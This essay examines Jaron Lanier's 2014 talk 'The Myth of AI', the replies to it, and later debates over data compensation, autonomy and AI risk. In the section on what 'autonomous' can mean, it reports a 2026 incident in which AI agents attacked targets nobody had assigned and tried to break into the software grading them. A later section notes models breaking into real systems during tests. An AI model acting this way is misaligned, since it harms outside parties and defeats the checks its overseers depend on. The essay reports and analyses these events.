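# Jaron Lanier's "The Myth of AI" (2014) and the Replies to It

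## The talk and its claim that AI is a mythology

*The Myth of AI* (2014) is a talk by the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Edge.org, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes conversations with scientists and technologists, released it on 14 November 2014 as a forty-minute recording with a transcript. Lanier argued that the phrase "artificial intelligence" covers both a set of useful techniques and a story in which computing is producing a new kind of being that will surpass people. He wanted to keep the techniques and drop the story, which he called a mythology. Edge lists eighteen contributors to the discussion of the talk, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

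### The occasion

Lanier was reacting to the news. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had spent much of 2014 warning about AI. In June he told CNBC that he had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious to "keep an eye on what's going on", as Weiss reported in *Elon Musk* (2014). In August he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on what might happen once machines surpass humans in general intelligence; The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* recounts the sequence. By October he was comparing AI to summoning a demon, as reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). The physicist Stephen Hawking said on HBO in June that AI "could be a real danger in the not-too-distant future", a remark that International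 Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* quotes. His more famous statement, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", comes from a BBC interview that Zipkin covered in *Stephen Hawking* (2014) on 2 December, too late for Lanier to have been answering it.

Four days after publication, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, described the conversation on its website as partly a discussion of Bostrom's book (MIRI 2014). Brockman's introduction does discuss the book, but Lanier named Musk and Hawking and never mentioned Bostrom. He was responding to the worry about AI as it had reached the newspapers.

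Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words "on, but not limited to, Lanier's piece". Edge calls such a set of comments a Reality Club. The format makes the exchange harder to judge because contributors had room for only a position and perhaps one argument, and they were free to ignore Lanier altogether.

Lanier was a technology industry insider. He co-founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual reality goggles, in the 1980s, and had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009. He had also been chief scientist of a company that Google bought, a purchase that he said in the talk got Google into face recognition.

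### Techniques and story

Face recognition is a good example of what Lanier wanted to keep. Engineers gather a corpus, a large collection of human-made examples, rather than writing rules for telling faces apart. Here the examples are photographs labeled with the right names. The engineers give the program a formula with many adjustable numbers. For each photograph, the program outputs a name, compares it with the right one, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the formula works fairly well on photographs outside the collection. Translation software of the kind he described also relies on examples, matching phrases in a new document with phrases that people have already translated.

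Lanier said repeatedly that he loved this work, and he thought it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning networks. He objected to "a layer of religious thinking" on top of the engineering, a version of the Frankenstein story in which face recognizers and translators are steps toward creating a superior and dangerous form of life. This objection is the basis for the talk's most quoted idea, that AI would probably be less of a threat if it were real than it is as a "fake thing".

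The harms Lanier had in mind all come from people believing the story. One is the "AI winter", when researchers promise too much and disappoint their funders, and careers and startups fail. He noted that this complaint was common and that he was adding nothing to it. Another is in brain science, where he thought the habit of claiming to understand things before anyone does misleads young researchers. A third is economic, because people easily forget the unpaid translators behind a service that has a name and a face.

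Lanier also saw harm in recommendation engines. A person who believes a program is intelligent tends to accept what it offers, whether a film or a date, and cannot know what they would have chosen otherwise. The program then learns from those choices. If most of the people in its data grew up choosing from what it showed them, it is partly recording its own influence, and Lanier saw no way to separate measurement from manipulation. A legitimate system would need to observe a group of people whom its recommendations had never influenced. He expected the result to be "a rise of nonsense" rather than a rise of evil.

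The feedback problem is real, but the mythology may have little to do with it. A recommender that learns from choices it has shaped would have the same defect even if everyone called it sorting software. Thinking of a program as a mind could make people defer to it more, but Lanier offered no evidence that it does. He also gave no estimate of how dangerous real AI would be, which he needed to support his claim that fake AI is the greater threat.

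### The comparison with religion

Lanier drew two independent parallels with religion. The first concerns what people believe. He said that people who expect a singularity are waiting for a threshold like the end of days, after which a single entity holds supreme power and everyone lives in awe of it. He argued that technical people who had rejected traditional religion had rebuilt some of its superstitions.

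The other parallel is that priests have often told people to labour for a god when the labour supported the priests. Lanier's example was the pyramids, whose builders were told they were serving a deity when "on the ground" they were serving an elite. In the digital economy, translators and everyone else whose work goes into a corpus contribute "mostly to the fortunes of whoever runs the top computers", but the new elite can say that these people are helping the AI.

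The resemblance to religion in content is still easy to find. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way", but he also described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". That is close to the historical determinism Lanier complained of. But a forecast that resembles an apocalyptic prophecy can still be correct, and checking it requires looking at the machines. Amodei also argues for specific risks from systems with specific abilities, and those arguments don't depend on the idea of a rite of passage.

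The parallel with a priesthood does not require anyone to lie, because a priest can believe in the god. Lanier said that he liked the people who had done well out of cloud computing and that he was probably one of them.

He also complained that ordinary vocabulary doesn't distinguish the technical work from the myth. This didn't worry Kelly. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, the version of his reply on his blog, The Technium, he observed that our culture defines "real" AI as whatever machines cannot yet do. Anything they can do gets another name, such as machine learning, so AI in the strict sense is always in the future and will "remain a myth" even when everyone uses AI all day.

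This was a poor prediction of how the word would be used. Companies now attach "AI" to nearly everything, and the current complaint is that the label oversells their products. The linguist Emily M. Bender said on a podcast covered by GeekWire that calling a transcription program "artificial intelligence" makes it sound like more than it is. Lanier's worry about using one word for two things has held up better than Kelly's reason for dismissing it.

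### What "autonomous" can mean

Lanier's most concise statement of the myth is that it creates the illusion of a "freestanding autonomous artificial intelligent creature". "Autonomous" here can mean that the machine is a person with a life of its own, that it does not depend on human data, or only that it acts without anyone supervising each step, as even a thermostat does.

The talk attacks the ideas that computers are people and that AI is independent of data. Lanier began with the first, complaining that companies give their services human personas, and named Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. He used the example of human translators to show that such services depend on data. He did not object in principle to programs acting unsupervised. In his opening minutes he granted that a program must have "some kind of autonomy" to be a program, and when he later doubted that an algorithm could run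 a fleet of killer drones, he was talking about the algorithms of 2014.

The case for AI risk needs only one of the three meanings, unsupervised action. Musk's October warning, which Geier quoted in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014), concerned a machine that improves itself and whose "utility function is something that's detrimental to humanity". A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which a decision-maker tries to maximize. The danger Musk described does not depend on the machine being a person or on where its training data came from. Geier's article, however, opened with HAL 9000, Skynet and machines that "become sentient". Lanier was right that the public conversation was presented in mythical terms, and Musk contributed to this with his talk of a demon, but the underlying claim about risk was distinct from the myth.

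Twelve years after the talk, AI companies sell systems that act without supervision. Amodei's January essay defines powerful AI partly as a system that can carry out tasks lasting "hours, days, or weeks" autonomously, asking for clarification when it needs to. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes an incident from later that year. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had assigned and that had nothing to do with the task. The agents also tried to break into the software that was grading them. Because such models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, they completely fail Lanier's test for a freestanding creature, but the attacks still happened. It would not have helped much if the writers had withdrawn their work, since that might make the next model worse but would leave the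 present one running. Showing that such an incident could lead to catastrophe requires further argument about a machine's goals and what it can reach, but that argument does not depend on whether the machine is a person.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, made a critique very like Lanier's, with the same ambiguity. They objected to a vision they called "actually existing AI", which they found in the mission statements of the leading laboratories and broke down into competition with humans, autonomy and centralization. Like Lanier, they praised the techniques, naming transformer networks and reinforcement learning, and criticized the goal of surpassing people. They also argued that intelligence is social, a product of institutions and shared memory more than of individual minds, and that the "myth of 'autonomy'" hides both the workers behind a system and the small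 technical elite that controls it.

Siddarth and colleagues, though, defined autonomy as independence from human "input and oversight". A system can have input without oversight. The agents in the 2026 incident had human input throughout but lacked oversight where it mattered. Siddarth and colleagues were more worried about oversight than Lanier was. They thought that systems which autonomously pursue ambitious goals are especially prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. Their remedy was to build limited systems tied closely to human institutions. So one can reject the myth of the freestanding machine and still regard unsupervised machines as dangerous.

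### Who profits from the story

Lanier said that the mythology enriches the people who run the computers, but he did not say that the warnings of 2014 were marketing. He respected Musk and Hawking "tremendously" and called their alarm a "silly way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going", though he said it might be useful as a call for more human agency.

Siddarth and colleagues explained how the enrichment could happen. If engineers judge a system by how much it does alone, they will favour designs that put more resources into the system itself and involve fewer people. Such designs need a great deal of capital and leave the decisions to a few. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Their example was Microsoft, which in a single year put $1 billion through OpenAI into GPT-3, a language model built by a staff of about 150. Some of the group worked for Microsoft,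 as they disclosed.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. A review of its first chapter, HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), quotes their claim that "'AI' is a marketing term" and their definition of hype, roughly the inflation of a thing so that people feel they must buy or invest early or miss out. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from the book, Bender and Hanna trace the term "AI" to the mathematician John McCarthy. He wanted a name for a 1956 workshop and also wanted to keep out Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics, with whom he did not get along. The book's website describes AI hype as "a mask for Big Tech's drive for profit". According to Scroll.in's summary of their view, people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction share a religious-like faith in the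 technology that dominates debate and leaves the companies in control.

Their definition of hype fits the promises better than the warnings, since a warning of extinction does not obviously give people a reason to buy anything. To cover the warnings, one has to assume that they make AI look powerful and so attract investors. That may well happen, but it is a poor explanation of the 2014 warnings. Hawking, Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees had no AI products, although Bostrom and Rees had books to sell. Brockman mentioned Rees's earlier book of warnings in his introduction. Musk did hold stakes in AI companies, but said he was not seeking a return.

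The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for means to slow AI if necessary. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman had also put off OpenAI's stock market listing, citing safety work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning of his own. Giving up a job or delaying a listing is expensive, which makes it less likely that the warnings are only advertising, though a company may have more than one reason for a delay.

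Critics still saw self-interest in it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made the most careful case. Karpf believed that Amodei meant what he wrote, but thought all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was preparing its own listing and was "not worried enough to delay going public".

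Yet opponents of a slowdown can have a financial motive too. Nvidia, which sells the chips, would lose money in a slowdown, and its chief executive advised people to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the calls for restraint are collusion at the expense of paying subscribers. If a financial motive were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit both speeding up and slowing down.

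A speaker's motive affects how strongly their statement counts as evidence. That strength depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false. If an executive would warn of disaster in either case, because warnings bring in investors or favourable rules, the warning carries no information. A listener who had put the chance of disaster at one in ten should leave it there. Exposing the motive removes a reason to believe the claim but gives no reason to disbelieve it, which people overlook when they dismiss a warning as "only marketing". Speakers without such a motive may also lack expertise. Hawking gained little by his warning, but he was a physicist, and the people who know the systems best mostly work for the companies that sell them.

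The remaining evidence, such as the record of what the agents did in the OpenAI incident, does not rest on anyone's word. Lanier's own charge, that the people who supply the data go unpaid while the owners of the computers grow rich, can likewise be checked against contracts and accounts, whatever anyone's motives were.

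## The people behind the data, and whether they should be paid

Lanier based his economic complaint on the example of machine translation. For three decades, he said, researchers looked for a compact program that could translate with little more than two dictionaries. Their hope came partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose work in the 1950s suggested that language has a small and elegant core. Lanier thought the hypothesis was reasonable, but nobody could make it work. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results from phrase matching, which needs a huge collection of human translations.

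The stock of example translations goes out of date because news and slang change daily, so the operators have to keep collecting new ones. They take them from translators, millions of them by Lanier's estimate, who don't know about it and get nothing for it. Meanwhile, the translators' pay and prospects decline. Customers see only the service's persona and none of this.

Clients paid most of these translators for the original work, but the translators are not paid when it is reused as data. Much of the legal argument since 2014 has been about whether anyone owes them for that reuse.

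Lanier expected people to object that new technology always ruins somebody, and that nobody should have propped up the makers of buggy whips once cars arrived. He replied that cars don't need buggy whips, but translation software does need translations. This shows that the occupation isn't obsolete, but not that the software needs everyone in it. A service might depend on fresh work from a thousand translators and still put nine thousand others out of business.

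People also told Lanier that translators get something back through free and cheaper services. He called these informal benefits, which help people only in real time. A musician who lives from gig to gig, for example, earns nothing on a day when a child is sick. Formal benefits such as employment, savings and property support people through such days, and he thought they were the difference between a city and a slum. This is a good argument that free software can't replace an income, but a weaker one for paying people for their data, since a public pension would also help them through a bad week.

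### What has happened to translators

The decline is easier to find in surveys than in official statistics. Slator, a news service for the language industry, reported a US government estimate of 78,300 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* puts the number at 73,900 in 2025, about 6% lower, and projects 2% growth by 2035. Median pay rose from $57,090 to $60,170 over the same two years, roughly in line with inflation. But the pay figures leave out the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs and are often the first to lose work when companies outsource less.

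Freelancers describe a worse situation. *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (The Next Web, 2024) covered a British survey in which 36% of translators had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (The Brussels Times, 2025) reported that among 114 members of a Belgian federation, turnover fell in 2024 for just over a third and rose for just under a third. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) found that 29.4% of those who answered the question were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI tools. Of the roughly 2,750 people invited, 175 finished the questionnaire, and struggling translators may have been more willing to respond. *Work Prospects for Linguists* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reported at the start of 2026 that 42% of the members who answered a British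 institute's poll were pessimistic about the year ahead, while the rest were optimistic or neutral.

The work itself has changed too. In China, machines alone handle nearly 30% of translation tasks, and people correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing, in about 40%, according to industry figures reported by 樊 (2026) in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' jobs?"). The industry's output shrank in 2025, although the count excludes technology companies that sell AI translation. The British *Translators Work Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* links more post-editing to a feeling that pay is unfair. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) reports that interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions described heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

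Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, fits Lanier's argument rather well. Each correction pairs a flawed sentence with a good one, and a developer can use these pairs to improve the machine.

### Why one translator cannot bargain

Suppose a translation service learns from a million examples, 100 from each of ten thousand translators, and gets 10% of sentences wrong. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) notes that language models improve as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent usually between 0.3 and 0.5. If some translators leave and a fraction *r* of the examples remains, the new error rate is about 10% × *r*^(−0.3) at the low exponent and 10% × *r*^(−0.5) at the high one.

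When one translator leaves, the error rate rises from 10% to between 10.0003% and 10.0005%, a change too small for any customer to notice. When half leave, it rises to between 12% and 14%. If only a hundred stay, the service gets 40% of sentences wrong at the low exponent and all of them wrong at the high one.

Suppose the service earns $10 million a year, in proportion to the number of sentences it gets right. An equal split among the translators would give each $1,000. But if one translator left, the owner would lose only $33 to $56, so the owner would have no reason to offer her more than that to stay. Paying every translator that much would take 3 to 6% of revenue.

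She probably won't get even the $33, because another translator can sell similar examples for less. RadicalxChange's *data coalitions and escrow agents* describes this race to the bottom as a reason not to treat data as individual private property, because anyone who expects the data to be sold anyway might as well sell first and for less. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) treats it as well established that a single work's marginal value in the huge collections behind today's models is often close to zero.

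Acting together, the translators could put the whole $10 million at risk, but that doesn't entitle them to all of it. The service would also earn nothing without its computers and engineers, and the same reasoning would justify giving them the full sum. The example shows only that there is a lot of money to bargain over and that translators can't bargain for it individually.

Lanier had proposed paying people for data in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, a year before the talk. The collective version came later. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which Lanier wrote with the economist Glen Weyl and three others, proposed treating data at least partly as labor instead of as a free resource. In a Brookings Institution summary with the same title, Lanier and Weyl blamed monopsony, a market in which so few companies buy something that they can hold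 its price down. They thought more competition would help but might not be enough. The example supports their view, since perfect competition among buyers would still leave each translator with $33 to $56.

So they proposed "data labor unions", which would bargain over payment, organize strikes and certify the quality of the data their members supply. Under their proposal, regulators would shift ownership of data to users and consider a minimum data wage. A later law review note, *Data Unions*, proposed that elected unions also negotiate which uses of the data to allow.

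A data strike, though, would take effect more slowly than an ordinary strike. A bus drivers' strike stops the buses, but if translators went on strike, the existing program would keep translating and get worse only as the language changed. The union's strength therefore depends on Lanier's premise that the service needs fresh examples every day, which is truer of slang and news than of grammar.

### Data dignity and the problem of tracing

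Lanier's 2023 New Yorker essay, "There Is No A.I.", applied these ideas to large models. It used the name "data dignity" for the proposal that people get credit and payment for the data AI systems use. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), the description of a Berkeley lecture about the essay, calls it a figure-ground inversion to see the model as a collaboration among the people who supplied its text and images instead of as a participant. To explain an output, one would calculate which inputs influenced it most.

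In another short essay, USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier granted that the two views are technically equivalent. He preferred his own because of what it prompts people to do, such as removing the influence of data from malicious or incompetent sources. Nielsen, in *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian*, quotes his example of a reporter who gets paid when a chatbot relies on her reporting and shares some of the responsibility for the result. Lanier still held these views in a June podcast, which Boran (2026) recounts in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*. He compared a language model to a version of Wikipedia whose contributors were less visible and far less willing. He also noted with some amusement that chatbots now write fluent defences of data dignity because their training data contains so much about it.

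Calculating how much each example contributed is the hard part. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) defines an example's value in the usual way, as how much less likely a given output becomes if developers remove that example from the training data. Measuring this directly requires training a new model from scratch without the example. It would take ten thousand new models to measure the contribution of each of the ten thousand translators above, and a million to measure each example separately. Researchers have approximations, but they are still working on reliable ones for the largest models.

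Even a perfect measure of how the output changes without each person's data can undervalue contributors. If two translators supplied the same rendering of an idiom, removing either leaves the output unchanged, so each gets a value of zero, although the output depended on having one of them. The Shapley value, a fairer rule from economics, averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Here it gives each translator half the credit, but it takes far more computing because the number of possible groups doubles with every contributor. Both methods only estimate who added what to the model, and the amount of money to share still depends on bargaining or law.

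Governments could avoid tracing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers taxing something easier to measure and using the revenue to help creators, with credits for companies that already compensate them. But the tax may miss those who profit most from other people's work.

### Who gets the money

Much more money is paid for data now than in 2014, but it mostly goes to whoever owns the archive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas listed 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 and counted seven that compensate the original creators. They said the other seventeen reward only intermediaries. That slightly overstates the case, because their list marks several of these as unclear, partial or not applicable, and includes the purchase of a whole software company. The pattern is still clear in the deals with known terms.

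| Deal | Reported price | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | over $250 million across five years | none for journalists |
| Reddit and Google | about $60 million a year | none for users |
| Freepik and unnamed AI firms | 2 to 4 cents an image | none |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book | half to the author |
| Le Monde and AI companies | undisclosed | 25% to journalists |

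Reddit's many scattered users got nothing, while Le Monde's journalists got their quarter share through a union, as Lanier and Weyl would have predicted.

US courts have given creators only limited support. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, meaning that it needed no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Authors and publishers received that money because Anthropic had pirated the books. If it had bought one copy of each, the ruling would have entitled them to nothing beyond the cover price. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm could win. Earlier that year Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson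 Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing product. All three were trial-court decisions.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a platform, something like a stock photography site, where customers can buy a creator's work or generate their own with an AI trained on it. A creator who leaves takes her data with her. Without compensation for her data, she stays only if her work sells, so the platform keeps the price of creators' work low enough to preserve her sales. If the law requires compensation, her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her there. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work and steer customers to the AI. A weaker creator ends up selling nothing and earning income only from her data.

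Both creators are better off in this model, and customers are worse off. It is hard to say whether Lanier should be pleased, because the creator gets the payment he wanted for her but gains no customers. The result also depends on her being able to withdraw her data, and a translator whose work has been on the web for ten years cannot do that.

### Systems that learn from their own effects

Lanier's complaint that recommendation systems cannot distinguish measurement from manipulation is also about where data come from. Suppose 1,000 subscribers would like two films equally, and half the people who are recommended a film watch it. If the service happens to recommend the first film to 600 people and the second to 400, it records 300 viewings of the first and 200 of the second. A program that learns only from viewings will then recommend the first film more often, and the next month's viewings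 will seem to confirm that choice.

An engineer who also records what each person was offered can divide 300 by 600 and 200 by 400 and find no difference. Companies can also withhold recommendations from a random group, which is close to the undisturbed observatory Lanier asked for. So he was too pessimistic when he said there was no way to know. But people in that group have already had years of recommendations, and their friends still receive new ones. The experiment measures only the effect of this month's recommendations, so Lanier was right that we can't recover the tastes people would have had without the system.

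Language models that learn from machine-written text have a related problem, which can arise even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose an idiom appears once in every thousand sentences. A random sample of a thousand sentences will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample can't learn the idiom. Over several generations of models trained this way, the rare material disappears. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, found such a decline when each model learned from its predecessor's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that developers can avoid it by adding machine-written text to the original human text instead of replacing the human text.

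This only partly supports the buggy-whip argument. As machine translations fill the web, work by people becomes more valuable to developers. But much of the protection comes from old human text, which developers already have.

### Whether AI still needs people's work

In the USC Annenberg essay, Lanier wrote that a model "simply finds hidden correspondences in what people did". That was never true of all AI. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and the rules of Go, with no human games. It played against itself, searching ahead for moves better than its first guesses. After each game, training adjusted the program to favour the moves the search rated highly and to predict the winner more accurately. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion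 Lee Sedol.

The rules of Go determine who won. Mathematics and programming are similar because software can check a final answer or run a piece of code. A developer can therefore have a language model attempt a problem many times and adjust it toward the attempts that pass. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had done this without human-written examples of reasoning, and that the model's score on a demanding school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, the model still depended on human data, because it had first learned from an enormous amount of human text.

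By November 2026, such methods had gone far beyond school mathematics. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, says roughly that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot succeed with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

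No corpus contained that proof. The system arguably recombined ideas mathematicians had published, as mathematicians themselves do. If recombination can settle a question they had been unable to answer, calling it recombination sets no useful limit on what AI can do.

In the Guardian interview, Lanier had already called the idea of AI surpassing human ability silly "because it's made of human abilities", and compared AI to a car, which goes faster than a runner without being a better runner. He is right that the abilities came from people, who wrote the mathematics the model learned from, built Lean and posed the conjecture. Their work supports a claim to credit, and perhaps to payment, though it would be hard to decide which of several thousand mathematicians to pay. But AI's human origins don't show that it can't surpass human ability, and the car is still faster whether or not we call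 it a better runner. If "made of human abilities" covers AlphaGo Zero because people invented Go and wrote the program, then it covers anything people could ever build, and no result could count against his claim.

The reply also does little to strengthen the contributors' bargaining position. The more a system improves through answers that software can check, the less its owner needs new work from the people whose writing it was first trained on. Translators have more leverage than mathematicians, because only a person who speaks the language can judge whether a translation of this week's slang is right. AI companies pay for that kind of judgment in many fields. Mercor, which supplies them with experts by the hour, had reached about $450 million in annualized revenue by 2025. The experts are paid for each job and usually have no continuing claim on the model, so they still earn nothing when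 they are too sick to work.

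## Whether the danger lies in the device or in the AI

Lanier answered the fear of a machine takeover with a thought experiment. Suppose somebody works out how to 3-D print a small, cheap drone that can fly up to a person and kill them. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists make so many of these drones that nobody can find them all and shut them down. In the other, "some kind of big data scheme" takes over 3-D printers by itself and sends out the same drones. Lanier asked whether it matters which of these happens.

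Lanier thought it made almost no difference whether a person or an AI controlled a dangerous device. He argued that people die because of the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the world, so a drone is equally deadly whoever or whatever sends it. Even a random process would be deadly, he said, if there were enough drones. He thought no algorithm was yet good enough to run such a fleet, whereas dangerous devices were about to become common. He concluded that policy should deal with the devices, and that working on "some sort of autonomy algorithm" instead was "totally misdirected". He suspected that technologists preferred to think about AI because controlling the devices would require a new social structure "that isn't perfect anarchy".

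Lanier's argument is sensible as advice about drones. A rule that keeps explosives off hobby aircraft protects people from teenagers, terrorists and software, and nobody has to predict which will come first. But Lanier drew the broader conclusion that preventing AI from ever happening "would have nothing to do with the actual problem that we fear". This follows only if it generally makes little difference whether a human or an AI operates the device, and his example assumes that by having both do "exactly the same thing".

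### What the operator adds

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, objected to Lanier's view in a note to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He compared it to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. The comparison is a little loose, because people 50,000 years ago had much the same hands and brains as we do but no drones, and a lot of what changed was accumulated knowledge. Still, that knowledge belongs to the operator rather than the device, and people needed it to invent the drone.

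Lanier's example leaves out how much the death toll depends on the operator's capability. Suppose each drone that reaches its target kills one person. A group launches ten a day, one in five gets through, and the police find the workshop after ten days, so 20 people die. A more capable operator with the same printer also launches ten a day, but three in five get through and the workshop stays hidden for a hundred days. That operator kills 600 people, thirty times as many, although each drone that gets through does the same harm.

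The capable operator could be a person or an AI. Unlike a random process, either could notice that the police had started jamming radio signals and change the design, or switch to another weapon when a ban made drone parts scarce. In Lanier's second scenario, the AI has already taken over other people's printers, so it can acquire actuators that nobody gave it. A policy about devices would then have to cover everything such an operator might obtain.

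Muehlhauser gave another example in reply to Kelly's remark that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. In 2012, automated trading software nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react, losing it more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. This is a fair answer to Kelly, but it supports Lanier on the question of actuators. The software wasn't clever, and the obsolete code that engineers had left on a server did enormous damage because it was connected directly to the stock market.

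### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has confirmed Lanier's point that a cheap flying weapon needs no AI to do terrible harm. Both armies fly small drones that cost a few hundred dollars, each steered by a human pilot who watches through its camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025) of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

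But Watling and Reynolds also estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operators. Jamming causes many of these failures, and software can help by steering the drone over the last stretch after the pilot loses contact. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, put the success rate at 10 to 20% without such guidance and 70 to 80% with it. If that is right, the software makes a drone three and a half to eight times as likely to succeed. The pilot still picks the target, so these drones are far from Lanier's self-directed fleet, but their AI component is not "of little importance".

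### Hacking and Claude Mythos Preview

In hacking, an AI's skill is easier to separate from the device. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

Mythos Preview could send commands to other computers over a network, like earlier models and anyone with a laptop, so it had no new actuator. Lanier had imagined two operators of different kinds with the same skill. In this case only the skill changed, and Anthropic thought that was reason enough to hold the model back. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of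 the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Part of Lanier's argument holds in this case. A criminal who used Mythos Preview to break into a hospital would do as much harm as a model that did so unprompted, so it doesn't much matter who is in charge. Project Glasswing also dealt with the devices, since its members were fixing the software that attackers would target. But Lanier's proposal to deal with devices *instead of* algorithms would have been bad advice, because nobody can quickly repair all the vulnerable software in the world, and keeping the model from most users gave defenders some time.

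An argument similar to Lanier's appeared in 2026, after several companies' models broke into real systems during tests. *主張：「超知能」近づく？* ("Opinion: Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?"), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Bender, argued that these incidents were security failures and that talk of runaway models shifts blame from the company to its product. They are right about the blame. But poor security and a capable attacker can both explain the incidents, because poor security matters more when more attackers can exploit it. The same mistakes would have been harmless in 2014, since no language model of that time could have broken into anything.

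### Winters and promises

Lanier's remaining claim is that no algorithm was good enough "for the time being". This was true when he made it but would eventually stop being true, so its force depends largely on how long he and the other contributors expected it to last.

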